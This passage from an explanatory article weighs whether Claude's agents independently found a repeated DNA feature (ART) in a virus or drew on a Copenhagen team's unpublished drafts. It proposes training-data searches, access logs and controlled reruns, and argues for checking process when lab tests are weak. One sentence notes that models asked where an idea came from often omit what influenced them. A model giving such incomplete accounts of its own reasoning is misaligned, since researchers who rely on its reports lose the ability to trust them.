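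### Would the agents have found it anyway?

Anyone with the virus's DNA sequence can check for the repeats, and Mestre, who says he saw them first, agrees that they are there. He disputes how the agents found them. The dispute therefore depends on two counterfactual questions. Would the agents have found ART if Claude had never learned anything from the Copenhagen team? And would they have found it with less guidance from Anthropic's biologists?

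Yoon and colleagues' session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. The researchers attribute this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the agent noticed the repeats and didn't just recite something about them. But a model that had learned that such repeats were interesting would also have to notice them, so its transcript and internal signals could look the same.

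Other records would be more useful for the question about training. Anthropic could let an outsider search the training data for Mestre's drafts. Not finding them would nearly settle the question, although a search might miss a paraphrase. Finding them would show that Claude could have learned from them, but not that it did or needed to. Access logs could show whether anyone on the biology team had opened the Copenhagen conversations.

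The most direct experiment would be to train Claude again without the disputed material, but this would be extremely expensive. A cheaper one would be to show the same DNA to an older model that finished training before the Copenhagen team shared anything. If the older model flagged the repeats as new and important, the unpublished work evidently wasn't necessary. If it didn't, the reason might be that it is a weaker model. Anthropic's announcement is now public, so the researchers would also have to keep the model off the web.

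The researchers could measure the effect of guidance by running the search with the original instructions and with vaguer ones, such as a request to look for anything unusual in viral DNA, and comparing how often the agents found ART. The original search used 215.6 million tokens, so 30 reruns would take about 6.5 billion. Thirty reruns of only the session that found ART might take about 7 million, since the 949 sessions averaged about 227,000 tokens each. That would test whether an agent notices the repeats once it is looking at that stretch of DNA, but not whether the agents would have reached it.

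Anthropic would also need to disclose any earlier searches, because readers can't tell from the record of a successful search how many other prompts the team had tried.

Some obvious checks wouldn't help much. Both sides' explanations predict that repeating the search with the same model and prompt would succeed, so a repeat would only show whether the find was a fluke. Mestre's dated files could establish that his team was first, but not that Claude used their work. Asking Claude where it got the idea would be easy but is probably the worst check, because models often leave out what influenced them. It would be more revealing if Claude, without web access, could supply unpublished details that appear only in Mestre's drafts, but failure would prove little.

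In early October, Bot Mutiny found no evidence that resolved the dispute.

### Where process checks matter most

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) explains why verification differs so much between fields. In mathematics and in searches for better programs, a computer can often check a candidate solution as soon as a model generates it, at negligible cost. Researchers can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass, which has led to progress on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly, and its result is only partly informative.

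Because of the last of these differences, the process that produced a hypothesis still matters after the hypothesis passes a test. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Then 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes is still more likely to be false than true. If a more careful agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 500 are true, 400 true ones and 25 false ones will pass the same test, so 94% of those that pass will be true.

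So a biologist with a positive result has good reason to ask how the agent arrived at its hypothesis. A mathematician with a Lean proof doesn't, because Lean almost never accepts a false proof, however careless the agent that wrote it.

Whether a claim has an easy and decisive test matters more than whether it belongs to mathematics or biology. It is easy to check that ART's repeats exist, but someone who writes a proof in prose may wait a long time for a reliable verdict. There is no easy and decisive test yet for ART's function, and the claim that Claude found ART autonomously is about the process itself.

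Process checks also matter for the choices made before any test. Claude's agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and Anthropic's scientists can test only the systems that reach them. If the agents dropped a more important system for a bad reason, no experiment on ART will reveal the mistake, and someone would have to review the other 3,480 to find it.
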